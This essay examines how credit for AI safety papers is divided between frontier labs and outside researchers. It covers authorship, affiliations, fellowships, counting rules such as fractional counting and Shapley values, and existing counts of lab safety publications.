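# Who gets credit for AI safety research done jointly by AI labs and outside researchers

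## What it means for a safety paper to come from a lab or from outside

AI safety research is the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or by behaving in ways their makers never intended. Researchers work on it at universities, non-profit institutes, government bodies and the companies that build the systems. The companies that train the most capable general models, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called frontier labs, or labs for short. Researchers who don't work for a lab are outside researchers, even if a lab funds them.

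Lab staff and outside researchers often write safety papers together, and outsiders often write papers with money, advice or software from a lab. So a paper like this can reasonably be described as coming from a lab or from outside.

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) studied whether very capable AI models will fail by steadily pursuing a wrong goal or by acting erratically without serving any goal. They had models attempt the same question many times and split the error into a part that recurs across attempts (bias) and a part that changes from one attempt to the next (variance). The longer a model reasoned, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. The first author, Alexander Hägele, lists his affiliations as EPFL, a Swiss university, and the Anthropic Fellows Program, through which Anthropic funds and mentors researchers for a few months. When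 Anthropic launched the programme, it wrote that fellows would "not be officially employed" there. The last author, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, lists Anthropic as his affiliation.

Sohl-Dickstein also supplied the theory, which he proposed in 2023, that entities become less coherent as they become more intelligent. The 2026 paper includes his earlier survey, in which separate groups of people ranked AI models, humans, other creatures and organisations for intelligence and for coherence. He probably proposed the project too. Anthropic said when it launched the programme that mentors would lead projects, and it says that mentors now pitch ideas to fellows, who choose one and shape it with them. But neither the author list nor the acknowledgements show who proposed this project. In the acknowledgements, Hägele and colleagues thank eight people for discussions and name no funder.

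One could call this an Anthropic paper because of the fellowship, the senior author and the theory. One could also call it outside work, because its first two authors are fellows with university affiliations and its main experiments ran on models anyone could rent or download (one from Anthropic, two from OpenAI and the openly available Qwen3 family).

Papers are harder still to sort when a professor also works at a lab. Roger Grosse is an associate professor at the University of Toronto and a member of Anthropic's Alignment Science team. He also mentors for MATS, an independent scheme that pairs newcomers to safety research with established researchers, many of them lab staff. On his profile page, MATS offers newcomers "shovel-ready projects" with him in Toronto. If someone like Grosse were in the middle of Hägele's author list, the paper's origin would depend partly on which of his two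 jobs he chose to list.

### What a paper records about its origin

Author order, listed affiliations, and acknowledgments are the three standard signs of where a machine-learning paper came from.

By custom, the first author did most of the hands-on work and the last author is the senior person who supervised it. Authors in the middle may have contributed anything from half the experiments to one useful conversation. Authors don't always follow this custom. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) used coin flips to order the two first authors and the two senior authors on *Thought Anchors*, a study of which sentences in a model's reasoning do most to steer the rest. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026) declare four equal first authors in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, so the order of those four doesn't show who did the most.

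Author order also doesn't show where the idea came from, so some teams include a contribution statement. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) report in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that Peter Kirgis, the first author, built the agents with Andrew Schwartz and drafted the paper with Sayash Kapoor. Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan conceived the project, and two collaborators from outside the core team also contributed to its conception. Yamada and colleagues report that Cong Lu had the original ideas for their system, while David Ha and Jeff Clune provided "overarching guidance". Where such a statement exists, it is the best available record, though the contributors are describing their own work.

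A paper's list of authors can differ between versions. Darius Muglich and Johannes Forkel joined *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) between the conference's abstract and full-paper deadlines. The rules kept them off the conference submission, but their colleagues added them to the preprint. Dividing credit for the paper among its authors therefore gives a different result for each version.

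An affiliation is the institution an author chooses to list on a paper, and the choice can be hard to interpret. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes AI agents the team built to devise training methods that make other models behave better. Chen Yueh-Han, the first author, lists both "Anthropic Fellows Program" and "Anthropic" and gives a New York University email address. Perhaps Chen joined the staff after the fellowship, as some fellows do, or perhaps a fellow regards the programme as part of the company. Readers therefore can't tell from the first page whether the lead author is a lab employee or an outsider. Bogdan and colleagues list Duke University and an organisation called Aiphabet under the two first authors, but nothing under the two senior authors, Neel Nanda and Arthur Conmy, who were both Google DeepMind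 researchers at the time. They mention MATS only in the end notes.

Authors use acknowledgements to thank funders, mentors and suppliers who are not authors, and what they include varies a great deal. *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (2025), a study of how scientists adopt large AI models, lists Microsoft among its funders and credits OpenAI for free use of its services. Chen and colleagues thank ten people for feedback and conversation and mention no money. A brief acknowledgement could therefore mean that a lab gave nothing, or that nobody thought its help needed mentioning, perhaps because a fellowship's name was already on the first page.

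The same note can hide outsiders' help to a lab. In the acknowledgements of *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Anthropic researchers thank the philosopher David Chalmers and several other scholars for comments on drafts, and credit Derek Shiller with inspiring a control experiment they added in revision. A control experiment can decide whether a finding stands, but anyone who checked only the author list would miss Shiller's contribution.

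### How a lab takes part, and how much of it shows

Co-authorship is the easiest kind of lab involvement to identify, because a reader or a program can find the lab listed as an author's affiliation. For the reasons above, the affiliation doesn't show how much that author contributed.

Mentorship ranges from an occasional call to handing over a worked-out project and meeting about it every week. If a lab mentor becomes a co-author, readers can see the lab's involvement as long as the paper lists the mentor's affiliation. Otherwise, the mentor may be thanked in the acknowledgments. MATS tells applicants to its Anthropic stream that the mentors there tend to collaborate, co-mentor projects and share infrastructure, so a newcomer could get help from three or four Anthropic staff and publish with only one of them.

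Stipends and grants pay for people's time. Readers usually learn about a grant to a university group from a paper's funding statement. They usually learn about a stipend when the recipient lists the fellowship as an affiliation, as Hägele did, which depends on habit and timing. MATS says that fellows in the Anthropic stream often receive funding and further mentorship after the programme ends so that they can finish their papers. By the time such a paper appears, its first author may be back at a university and list only that affiliation.

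Support for computing works much the same way but is harder to trace. It can be cash for renting processors, or credits that give free use of a lab's paid service. Normally only a paper's acknowledgements would reveal either one, and fellows whose programme covers their computing have little reason to list it separately.

Researchers' access to models varies widely. At one end, they are ordinary paying customers of a lab. They name the models they used in their methods sections, so the dependence is visible even when nobody would call it a tie. It can still limit what outsiders can find out. In subliminal learning, for example, a model picks up a trait, such as a fondness for cats, by training on unrelated data produced by another model with that trait. Cloud and colleagues showed this in 2025 largely by fine-tuning OpenAI's models (giving them further training on new data) through OpenAI's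 own service. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) investigates why the effect happens, but it uses openly downloadable models because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning works. Anthropic counts the original study among its fellows' work, so that study relied on Anthropic for support and on a rival lab, OpenAI, as a vendor.

At the other end, some projects use models that are not on sale at all. Chen and colleagues ran one experiment on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. The paper reports this in a results section, so someone who checked only the first page and the acknowledgements would miss it. If the programme runs as advertised, such access is an exception among fellows' projects, because Anthropic tells applicants that they will mainly use public services and open models. For most fellows, then,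 the lab contributes money and people, both of which an outside funder could in principle replace.

Shared staff are the hardest link between a lab and a university to see. A professor who also holds a lab post brings the lab's priorities, and perhaps its unpublished knowledge, into a university group even if the lab gives the group no grant. Unless the paper lists both affiliations, a reader would need the professor's personal web page or payroll records to discover the link.

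### Three questions inside the word "credit"

People who ask who deserves credit for a paper may want to know who did the work, who made it possible, or who could have shaped or stopped it.

Hiring committees, and funders deciding whether to back a particular person, care about who had the idea, wrote the code, ran the experiments and drafted the text. The lab's stipend is nearly irrelevant to them because it doesn't show who did this work. They would want to know how much of *The Hot Mess of AI* was Hägele's and how much was Sohl-Dickstein's, and would learn more from a contribution statement or a phone call than from any list of institutions.

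Forecasters want to know where safety work gets done and whether it would continue if the labs lost interest, so they need to know how much each study depended on a lab. Funders assessing a whole field need to know this too. A study depended on a lab to the extent that, without the lab, it would not have happened or would have come out worse or later. This can be hard to judge, because nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. Hägele might have run the same experiments at EPFL with a different stipend, since the models were public. Or he might have worked on something else, because the theory and the person most eager to test it were at Anthropic. The experiment on an early Claude checkpoint in Chen's study is an easier case, because it could not have been run without Anthropic's permission.

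Readers judging a paper's independence ask who could have shaped or stopped the work, whether or not they did. A lab can influence a study without changing the results, for instance by choosing which projects to offer. Anthropic says its fellows work on questions that fit its own research priorities. A lab can also withdraw access to a model, and if it reviews what its staff publish, having one employee as an author may give it a say over the whole paper. A lab can have this influence without anyone behaving badly.

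Disclosure helps here, but it is split across separate statements. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) states who did what, then that Microsoft and the Sloan Foundation fund two of its authors, then that no author has competing interests. The last two statements are compatible, since a company can fund research without influencing its conclusions, but a sceptical reader will still want to see the funding statement before accepting that there are no competing interests.

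Even in ordinary cases, different parties may do the work, make it possible, and set the rules for publishing it. When a doctoral student runs a study on computing credits donated by a lab, the student does the work and the lab helps make it possible, but the lab may never see a draft. A lab employee who gives light advice and signs as a middle author does little of the work and little to make it possible, but may bring the paper under the lab's publication rules. A single label, "lab" or "outside", therefore misdescribes at least one of these roles.

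### Two ways of getting it wrong

Relying on printed affiliations can understate the labs' part in a paper. One of several rules for dividing credit gives all of it to the first author's institution. Under that rule, *Thought Anchors* is a Duke University paper with no credit to any lab. The supervision isn't counted because two people listed no affiliation. Printed affiliations also leave out mentors who never became authors, stipends that ended before publication, and unlisted computing budgets.

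Readers who meet research through a lab can also easily make the opposite error and credit the lab with work that outsiders did. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists fellows' papers beside those of employees, with no author names in the index and many of the summaries written as "we". One entry uses "we investigate" to describe a study of cases where models do worse when they have longer to think. That paper's first two authors, Aryo Gema and Alexander Hägele, also head *The Hot Mess of AI*, which is in the index too. Anthropic also calls a fellow's method for blocking new jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) a key component of the protections on its own models, and most people who hear about those protections will think of them as the company's work. A label is enough to prevent the confusion. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a collection of short research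 notes, the editors head one study "Anthropic Fellows Program" and print its authors' names underneath.

An analyst who notices how much lab help papers leave out might overcorrect by counting every paper with any lab tie as a lab paper. *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* would then count as OpenAI's work only because of some computing credits.

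## Rules for dividing credit, and what each does to the same paper

Counting every paper with a lab tie as a lab paper is one of many rules for dividing credit. Gauffriau (2020), in *Counting methods introduced into the bibliometric research literature 1970-2018*, found 32 rules proposed since 1981 and four older ones. Gauffriau had earlier looked at 99 studies in bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications, and in two thirds of them a different rule could have changed the results.

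This section applies each rule to the same invented paper, which has six authors and involves one frontier lab. The first author holds a fellowship from the lab, the second holds one from a non-profit scheme, and the third is a PhD student. The fourth and fifth work for the lab. The last author is a professor at the student's university who also has a post at the lab.

Let $n$ be the number of authors, and let $a_i$ be the fraction of author $i$ counted toward the lab, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). For the two employees $a_i$ is 1, and for the student and the scheme fellow it is 0. Analysts can reasonably disagree about its value for the professor and the lab fellow.

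### Counting by affiliation

Under whole counting, every institution on the paper gets one full paper. The lab's score is

$$W = 1 \text{ if } a_i > 0 \text{ for at least one author, and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

Under this rule, the lab, the university and the non-profit scheme each get 1, so one paper counts as three. Waltman and van Eck (2015), in *Field-normalized citation impact indicators and the choice of an appropriate counting method*, object that this favours fields where people co-author a lot. It would also favour labs that co-author a lot. A lab that put one employee on each of a hundred university papers would score the same as a lab that wrote a hundred papers by itself.

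Analysts use whole counting anyway, partly because a database search for a lab's name returns every paper on which the name appears at least once. Gauffriau distinguishes whole counting from complete counting, in which an institution gets one credit for each of its authors. The lab would then score at least 2 for our one paper. Both methods are often called "full counting", so it's worth checking which one a study used.

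First-author counting gives the whole paper to the first author's institution, so the lab's score is

$$F = a_1.$$

If only the first author gets credit, the result depends on how the lab fellow is classified. If she counts as outside, the lab gets no credit for a paper with two of its employees on it, and if she counts for the lab, it gets all the credit. Some analysts instead credit the last author or the corresponding author (the one who handles correspondence with the journal). Crediting the last author would make the score depend entirely on the professor. These rules are of little use where author order carries no information, as in an alphabetical list.

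Fractional counting divides one paper equally among its authors and then adds up the lab's part:

$$C = \frac{a_1 + a_2 + \dots + a_n}{n}.$$

For the six-author paper it gives four different answers, depending on two decisions.

| Professor | Lab fellow | Lab's share |
|---|---|---|
| Counts for the university | Counts as outside | 2/6 = 0.33 |
| Split between university and lab | Counts as outside | 2.5/6 = 0.42 |
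| Counts for the lab | Counts as outside | 3/6 = 0.50 |
| Counts for the lab | Counts for the lab | 4/6 = 0.67 |

The lab's share of the same six-author paper doubles from the top row to the bottom. Waltman and van Eck would choose the second row, since they count an author with two employers as half for each. Half is a convention, though, and if the professor spends one day a week at the lab, counting 0.2 for the lab might be fairer. The lab's share would then be 2.2/6, or 0.37.

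The fourth row is wrong if "lab" means people the lab employs. A computer program could still count the fellow for the lab, because fellowship names often include the lab's name. If the professor had listed only the university, the same program would miss the professor's lab job and report 3/6. That is the same share as in the third row, but it counts a different third person.

Some fractional methods divide credit for a paper equally among institutions instead of authors. Waltman and van Eck argue against this using the example of a paper with nine authors from one organisation and one from another. Dividing by organisation gives each 0.5, while dividing by author gives them 0.9 and 0.1. Nobody knows the true contributions, but nine people probably did more than one person. If one lab adviser co-wrote a paper with nine students from one university, dividing by institution would give the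 lab half the credit.

Splitting by institution also makes the result depend on what counts as one institution. Gauffriau gives the example of a paper that lists ten countries, including England, Scotland and Wales. If an analyst merges those three into the United Kingdom, every other country's share rises from 1/10 to 1/8. In the six-author paper, if the lab's fellowship programme counts as a separate organisation, there are four organisations with a quarter each, and the lab and its programme together hold a half. If the two are merged, there are three organisations and the lab holds a third, so counting the fellow as part of the lab reduces their combined credit. Sharing by authors avoids this problem, because merging two institutions doesn't change anyone else's share.

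### Unequal shares

Equal shares are crude, and 21 of the 32 newer methods in Gauffriau's review divide a paper's credit unequally. One gives the senior author twice as much as anyone else. If the professor is the senior author of the six-author paper, the professor gets 2/7 and the others get 1/7 each. Even with the lab fellow counted as outside, the lab's share is 4/7 if the professor counts as part of the lab and 2/7 if not. Another method divides the credit among principal investigators (the researchers who run the groups involved) and gives everyone else none. If the professor is the only principal investigator, the lab could get all of the credit or none of it, depending on how the professor is counted.

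The authors probably know best who did what. *Axiomatic Quantification of Co-authors' Relative Contributions* (2010) describes a method that averages every possible division of credit consistent with their ranking of one another. For six authors with no ties, the shares are about 0.41, 0.24, 0.16, 0.10, 0.06 and 0.03. If the six had ranked themselves in the printed order, the lab would get 0.16 of the credit for its two employees, about half of what it gets under equal shares. The method's weakness is the ranking, because a fellow who hopes for a job at the lab may not want to place her mentor fifth.

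### Any lab tie, and the primary organisation

Under the any-lab-tie rule, the lab scores

$$T = 1 \text{ if the paper has at least one lab tie, and } 0 \text{ otherwise,}$$

where a tie can be a lab author or mentor, a grant, a stipend, a computing credit or special model access. The six-author paper scores 1. It would still score 1 without the employees and the professor, because the lab paid the first author's stipend.

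An analyst could just as well count any paper with an outside author as an outside paper. The six-author paper would then count once for labs and once for outsiders, for a total of 2. The any-tie rule's bias toward labs also grows as analysts search harder, because checking acknowledgements and fellowship lists can add ties but not remove them. A rising count of lab-tied papers might therefore mean that labs are doing more, that authors have become more open about the help they receive, or that somebody searched harder.

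The primary-organisation rule gives the whole paper to whichever organisation an analyst judges to have led it:

$$P = 1 \text{ if the analyst judges that the lab led the paper, and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

Crediting the institution that led the work is closest to what people mean when they say that a paper "came out of" a place, but the analyst has to decide what counts as leading. One of the lab employees may have led the six-author paper if leading means having the idea, but an outsider probably did if it means doing most of the experiments. Counting authors doesn't settle it either, because the lab and the university have two each unless the analyst assigns the professor or the fellow to a different institution. Two careful analysts could come to opposite conclusions, so a study that uses this rule should publish its criteria and report how often its judges agreed.

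First-author counting, fractional counting and the primary-organisation rule all make the shares of a paper add up to one, while whole counting and the any-tie rule don't. Only the first three rules can support a claim that labs produced some percentage of safety research and outsiders produced the rest. Under whole counting, labs could be credited with 60 per cent of papers and outsiders with 80 per cent, because joint papers count in full for both.

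A rule whose shares add up to one can also discourage collaboration. If the two lab employees publish without the other four authors, fractional counting gives the lab credit for a full paper. Including those four may reduce the lab's credit to a third of a paper, even if they make the paper far better.

### What authors and contributors do

All of these rules except the any-tie rule and some versions of the primary-organisation rule start from the list of authors, so it matters who gets onto the list. In *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) says an author should meet all four of these conditions: making a substantial contribution to the design of the work or to its data, drafting the paper or reviewing it critically, approving the final version, and agreeing to answer for the accuracy and integrity of the whole work.

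Securing funding or giving a research group general supervision does not by itself qualify someone for authorship under ICMJE's rules. ICMJE says these people should be acknowledged, with a description of what they did. Authors have to answer for the work, and someone who only approved a grant can't explain an odd experimental result and shouldn't have to. ICMJE doesn't list model access as an example, but the same reasoning applies. If a lab only gives an outside team access to an unreleased model, supplying that tool doesn't qualify its staff for authorship.

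If a lab won't let outsiders use its model directly, a lab employee has to run the experiments. That counts as acquiring data, and ICMJE says anyone who has done that should have the chance to help with the draft and approve it. Under these criteria, an employee who becomes a co-author this way must approve the paper before it appears. A restriction on access can therefore give the lab some control over publication, even if nobody there intended it.

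It is unclear how closely safety researchers follow these criteria. In its *Authorship in Research Publication 2-week Challenge*, the UK Research Integrity Office notes that medical editors drew up the statement in 1985 and asks how well the criteria suit other fields. The Council of Science Editors, in *Authorship and Authorship Responsibilities*, finds them "not always practical" and warns that papers often include honorary authors who don't meet them. A lab manager listed as an author out of courtesy adds as much to the lab's fractional share as the person who wrote the code.

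The most common vocabulary for contribution statements is the Contributor Role Taxonomy, or CRediT. It became a US national standard in 2022, according to *Contributor Role Taxonomy (CRediT)*, a resource page from NISO, which maintains it. Its 14 roles include conceptualization (forming the ideas and aims), investigation (running the experiments), software, validation and writing the first draft.

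Three of the roles cover the kinds of help that labs give. In NISO's *CRediT role descriptors*, "resources" includes providing computing, "supervision" includes mentorship from outside the core team, and "funding acquisition" means obtaining the money for the project. The funding role credits the person who won the grant rather than the organisation that paid it, so a professor who applied for a lab's grant would get the credit, and the lab's name needn't appear in the statement. NISO allows the roles to describe people who are not authors, but publishers mostly use them for authors, so a mentor or supplier who isn't an author will usually be missing from the statement.

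NISO also says the taxonomy isn't meant to determine authorship. A reader can see from it that someone supplied computing, but not whether that person should have been an author.

Turning roles into shares of credit requires a weight for each role, and the shares depend on the weights chosen. Suppose the six authors report five roles. One lab employee conceived the project, and the other supplied the computing. The two fellows and the student ran the experiments, the lab fellow wrote the first draft, and the professor supervised. If each role is worth the same, the lab's employees hold two of the five, or 0.40. If running experiments and drafting count double, they hold 2/7, or 0.29. If conceiving the project counts triple and everything else counts once, they hold 4/7, or 0.57. Gauffriau lists a published method that works this way, and the analyst who uses it has to choose the weights.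 CRediT lets authors mark a contribution as lead, equal or supporting, but it doesn't supply weights. A contribution statement is therefore better read as a description than converted into a number.

### What would have happened otherwise

Affiliations and roles can't show how much a paper depended on the lab. One way to measure that is the lab's counterfactual contribution, the difference between what happened and what would have happened if the lab had not taken part.

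Let $v$ be the value of what a group of people would achieve. Say that the lab and the outsiders together produce a result worth 1. The lab alone would have managed 0.5 of it, perhaps a narrower study on one model, and the outsiders alone would have managed 0.2. The two contributions are then

$$\text{lab: } 1 - 0.2 = 0.8, \qquad \text{outsiders: } 1 - 0.5 = 0.5.$$

The two sides' shares of the credit add up to 1.3, more than the whole result. Working separately, the two sides would have produced 0.7 between them. The remaining 0.3 exists only because they worked together, and each side counts all of it as its own.

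Counterfactual contributions can add up to more than the whole result. *The Shapley Value*, a set of course slides by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, takes the extreme case where nothing happens unless everybody joins in. Every member then adds the whole result, so no way of dividing it can give all of them what they add. The sum can also be less than the whole. *Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019) gives the example of calculus, which Newton and Leibniz invented at roughly the same time. If either had not invented it, the other still would have, so each has a counterfactual contribution of zero.

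Sempere prefers the Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley. Imagine the parties joining one at a time, note what each adds on arrival, and average over every order in which they could arrive. In our example the lab adds 0.5 if it comes first and 0.8 if it comes second, and the outsiders add 0.2 or 0.5:

$$\text{lab: } \frac{0.5 + 0.8}{2} = 0.65, \qquad \text{outsiders: } \frac{0.2 + 0.5}{2} = 0.35.$$

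These add up to 1. Each side keeps what it could have done alone and takes half of the 0.3 that came from working together. For any number of parties, the share of party $i$ in a group $N$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The bracket is what $i$ adds to a set $S$ of parties already there, and the fraction is the proportion of arrival orders in which exactly those parties arrive before $i$. Shapley derived his value from a few axioms, listed in the *Shapley value* entry of the Encyclopedia of Mathematics. The shares must add up to the total, interchangeable parties must get equal shares, and a party's share of two separate results together must be the sum of its shares of each.

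Sempere argues that counterfactual credit can also lead people to choose badly. Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. Together they could pay for a project worth 15 units, or each could pay alone for a separate project worth 10. If each wants the most counterfactual credit, both choose the joint project, because each can claim all 15 units. That produces 15 units in total, while the separate projects would have produced 20. With Shapley values, each would get 7.5 from the joint project and 10 from a separate one, so they would choose the separate projects.

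But suppose Bob has already paid and can't take his money back. Alice can now complete the joint project and add 15 units, or pay for her own and add 10. A simple use of Shapley values still credits her with only 7.5 for the joint project, which would lead her to choose her own project even though it adds less. Defenders of Shapley values answer that Bob's money is now a fixed part of the situation, so Alice is the only party left in the calculation, and her Shapley value is the full 15. That seems right, but it requires somebody to decide whose choices are still open before calculating anything. In a field where a few funders watch one another and adjust, almost nobody's choice is completely fixed.

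The philosopher Derek Parfit rejected shares altogether as a guide to action. In one case from *Reasons and Persons* (Parfit 1984), four people are enough to save a hundred trapped miners, and a fifth could either join them or save ten other people alone. An equal split credits each of five rescuers with twenty lives, so joining looks better, and ten people die unnecessarily. In another case, the mission fails unless all four possible rescuers join. An equal split credits each with twenty-five lives, so one might leave to save fifty people elsewhere, and the hundred die. Parfit concludes that each of the four can count as saving all one hundred, with the help of the others. The blog post *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* applies the same idea to a debate with three judges, where the winner and the two judges who voted for her are each responsible for the whole win.

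Parfit and Sempere are partly answering different questions. A lab deciding whether to fund another fellow should ask what the money would change, even if the fellow's university could claim the same change. Someone dividing credit for a finished result among those who produced it needs the shares to add up to 100%.

Parfit points out that a set of acts can make a difference even when no single act in it does. If two labs would each have funded the same fellow, neither lab's money was necessary, so each lab's counterfactual contribution is zero. But the fellow might have had no funding if both labs had lost interest, so the right comparison in this case removes both labs together.

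Shapley values also produce odd results, because they can give people who could have done the work as much credit as the person who did it. Sempere imagines a post worth 100 units and several equally good applicants who would otherwise do nothing useful. With three applicants, the organisation gets 75 units and each applicant gets 8.33. (Sempere's figures for seven applicants, 85.71 and 2.38, are actually for six; the correct figures are 87.5 and 1.79.) A lab fellowship with many strong applicants is much like this, so the lab would get most of the credit for a fellow's paper, and each applicant it turned down would get as much as the fellow who ran the experiments.

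The result also depends on how the analyst groups the parties. Suppose the lab's part in the first example consists of a mentoring team and a computing team, and neither can add anything without the other. With three parties instead of two, each lab team gets 0.35 and the outsiders get 0.30. The lab's total rises from 0.65 to 0.70 only because the analyst counted its two teams separately.

### Why the inputs are guesses

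Estimating the 0.5 and the 0.2 is a harder problem, because they describe papers that nobody wrote. It isn't obvious what "0.2 of a result" means when the alternative is a weaker study, the same study a year later, or a different study.

With two parties and the paper's value set to 1, the lab's Shapley value is $(1 + a - b)/2$, where $a$ is what the lab would achieve alone and $b$ is what the outsiders would achieve alone. If $a$ could be anything from 0.3 to 0.7 and $b$ anything from 0 to 0.4, the lab's share could be anywhere from 0.45 to 0.85. The ranges for $a$ and $b$ are not wide for guesses about events that never happened. If each of the six authors is a separate party, there are 64 possible groups. The values of the empty group and the full group are known, which leaves 62 to guess.

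Some analysts replace $v$ with something measurable to avoid guessing. Gauffriau describes a method that calculates Shapley values from authors' citation counts. But these counts mostly reflect authors' earlier work, so the PhD student in our example would get very little credit, even if the paper would have failed without her.

A few cases are easier. When only the lab could supply the model, as with the early Claude checkpoint in Chen's study, the outsiders' value for that experiment is zero. A fellowship could compare applicants it narrowly accepted with those it narrowly rejected to estimate roughly what fellows would have done without it. For most papers, an honest estimate is a range, with the reasons for it.

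### Which rule for which question

The table gives the lab's score for the six-author paper under each rule. The last two scores depend on the invented values 0.5 and 0.2.

| Rule | Lab's score | Shares add up to one | What it can help to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole counting | 1 | No | Did anyone from the lab take part? |
| First-author counting | 0 or 1 | Yes | Where was the main hands-on researcher based? |
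| Fractional counting | 0.33 to 0.67 | Yes | Roughly how much of the labour came from the lab? |
| Any lab tie | 1 | No | Did the lab help in any way, or have any way to influence the work? |
| Primary organisation | 0 or 1 | Yes | Who led the project, in the analyst's judgement? |
| Weighted contribution roles | 0.29 to 0.57 | Yes | Who did which tasks? |
| Counterfactual credit | 0.8 | No | What would the world have lost without the lab? |
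| Shapley value | 0.65 | Yes | How should the parties divide a joint result? |

Across hundreds of papers, fractional counting is a fair substitute for contribution statements in estimating who did the work, because giving a first author too little credit on one paper may be offset by giving another too much elsewhere. It won't correct a consistent error, such as when professors always leave out their positions at AI labs.

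To judge whether a lab made a paper possible, analysts have to estimate whether the paper would exist without the lab's help. They can rarely do this for a whole field, but the any-tie count, which includes every paper with any tie to a lab, gives an upper limit if the ties are on record, because a paper can't have depended on special help from a lab that gave none. Fractional counting gives neither an upper nor a lower limit. A lab might employ a third of the authors on a paper that would never have existed without it, or two thirds on one that the others would have finished anyway.

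None of the rules measures who could have shaped or stopped a paper. The any-tie rule is a reasonable first filter, but a reader then has to look at the kind of tie. A past stipend gives a lab little control over a finished draft. Under fractional counting, one employee among twenty authors gives the lab only 0.05 of the credit, but that employee may have as much power to delay the paper as ten would.

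## Counts of safety papers by printed affiliation and by acknowledgement

Several people have applied rules like these to large numbers of safety papers. Some collected each lab's publications, while others searched a large set of papers for the labs' names. Their results differ widely, mostly because of choices they made before counting.

### What the labs put their names to

Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) wrote *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* to help funders avoid paying for research that companies would do anyway. They collected 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024 on building AI systems that are unlikely to cause large-scale harm through misuse or accident. Of these, 31 were about better ways for models to learn from human feedback, and 19 were about mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain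 what a model is doing from its internal workings. The total is out of date, but researchers making later counts reused the data and method.

A paper qualified if the company had published it on its website or if the first author listed the company as an affiliation. The team read through the three websites by hand. To find the first-author papers, they ran a program that searched for safety terms in the titles of preprints (papers posted online before peer review), then checked the results themselves.

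The two tests treat a paper led by an outsider differently. If a PhD student writes a paper with two lab employees in the middle of the author list, it fails the first-author test, however much the employees did. Under the other test, it counts as one full lab paper if the lab posts it on its website, so the lab's share of the credit depends on what its staff choose to post.

Two papers discussed earlier came out after July 2024, but the tests are easy to apply to them. Anthropic lists *The Hot Mess of AI* on its Alignment Science Blog, so the paper would pass the website test if the blog counts as part of the company's website. Whether it passes the first-author test depends on whether "Anthropic Fellows Program" counts as Anthropic. *Thought Anchors* fails the first-author test because its first authors list Duke University and Aiphabet. Two Google DeepMind researchers supervised the work,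 but the company would get credit only if it had posted the paper on its website. In both cases newcomers did the experiments and senior lab researchers guided them, yet a lab could easily get credit for one paper and not the other under these tests.

The opposite error is possible too. If a lab employee is first author and nine university researchers follow, the lab gets the whole paper.

Delaney and colleagues had trouble finding the papers as well as classifying them. A bug in their code excluded some papers from the first version, and they published a correction in September 2024. A reader on LessWrong, a forum where many safety researchers post, estimated that *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* missed about half of Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability output. One of the authors replied that both searches had missed most of those papers because their titles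 contained none of the keywords and the company's website didn't link to them. He declined to add them because updating only one company's list would have made the three lists inconsistent. That was reasonable, but it means the comparison between labs depends partly on how diligently each one updates its website.

A lab's count also depends on what it calls a paper. The team included Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* because Anthropic's site linked to it as a paper, and the author said they preferred to defer to each company on this. A lab that applies the label more loosely therefore gets a higher count.

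These 80 papers can't establish that most safety research comes from outside the top labs, though that may well be true. Another reader took the small total as strong evidence that it is, and guessed that outsiders had written more than 80 papers on unlearning (making a model lose a dangerous ability) alone. Delaney and colleagues left out every outsider-led paper that a lab helped with but didn't post, so comparing the 80 with everything else counts those joint papers as outside work.

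*List of AI safety papers from companies, 2023–2024* is based partly on the same spreadsheet. It mostly omits collaborations with outsiders, including those that came through MATS, which its compiler calls "pretty bad". It does include research that never became a paper. The compiler wanted safety researchers to score each item so that labs could be compared on quality as well as quantity, but gave up because scorers would be hard to find.

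The compiler also thinks that most of the credit for a lab's safety research belongs to the researchers, and that the lab contributes by paying them and giving them access to powerful models but detracts by making them publish less. This would apply equally to a fellow whom the lab pays but doesn't employ, so it is odd to leave the fellows' papers out. The compiler acknowledged having no principled policy on joint work.

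### Counting a lab's blog posts

For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke (2026) used only the labs' websites, collecting 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publications index. A language model read each title and estimated the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. Finke rounded the safety probability to yes or no and fitted a curve over time for each company. Anthropic's safety share fell, OpenAI's rose, and Google DeepMind's rose slightly.

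He was trying to find out how much of each lab's research is safety research, not who deserves credit for it. But his method implicitly assigns credit, because it counts everything on a lab's site as the lab's, no matter who wrote it, and leaves out anything the lab's staff co-wrote and published elsewhere.

A reader of Finke's forum post pointed out that many of Anthropic's safety posts appear only on its separate alignment site, which his program hadn't searched. Finke agreed that he should add it in a second version. Adding it would correct an undercount of Anthropic's safety work, but it would also bring in more outsiders, because the site lists fellows' papers too. If Anthropic's safety share rose as a result, Finke would need to report how much of the increase came from people Anthropic doesn't employ.

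Another commenter objected that Google DeepMind's safety share looks small because it publishes much science unrelated to language models, while no lab publishes most of its work on making frontier models more capable. Finke had assumed that successful results would come out after about six months, but the commenter said they rarely do. If the commenter is right, no count of publications can show what fraction of a lab's effort goes to safety. Finke had warned that a post on a company's front page and an entry in a paper index are different things, and he suggested that a better version would use preprints and perhaps weight them by number of authors.

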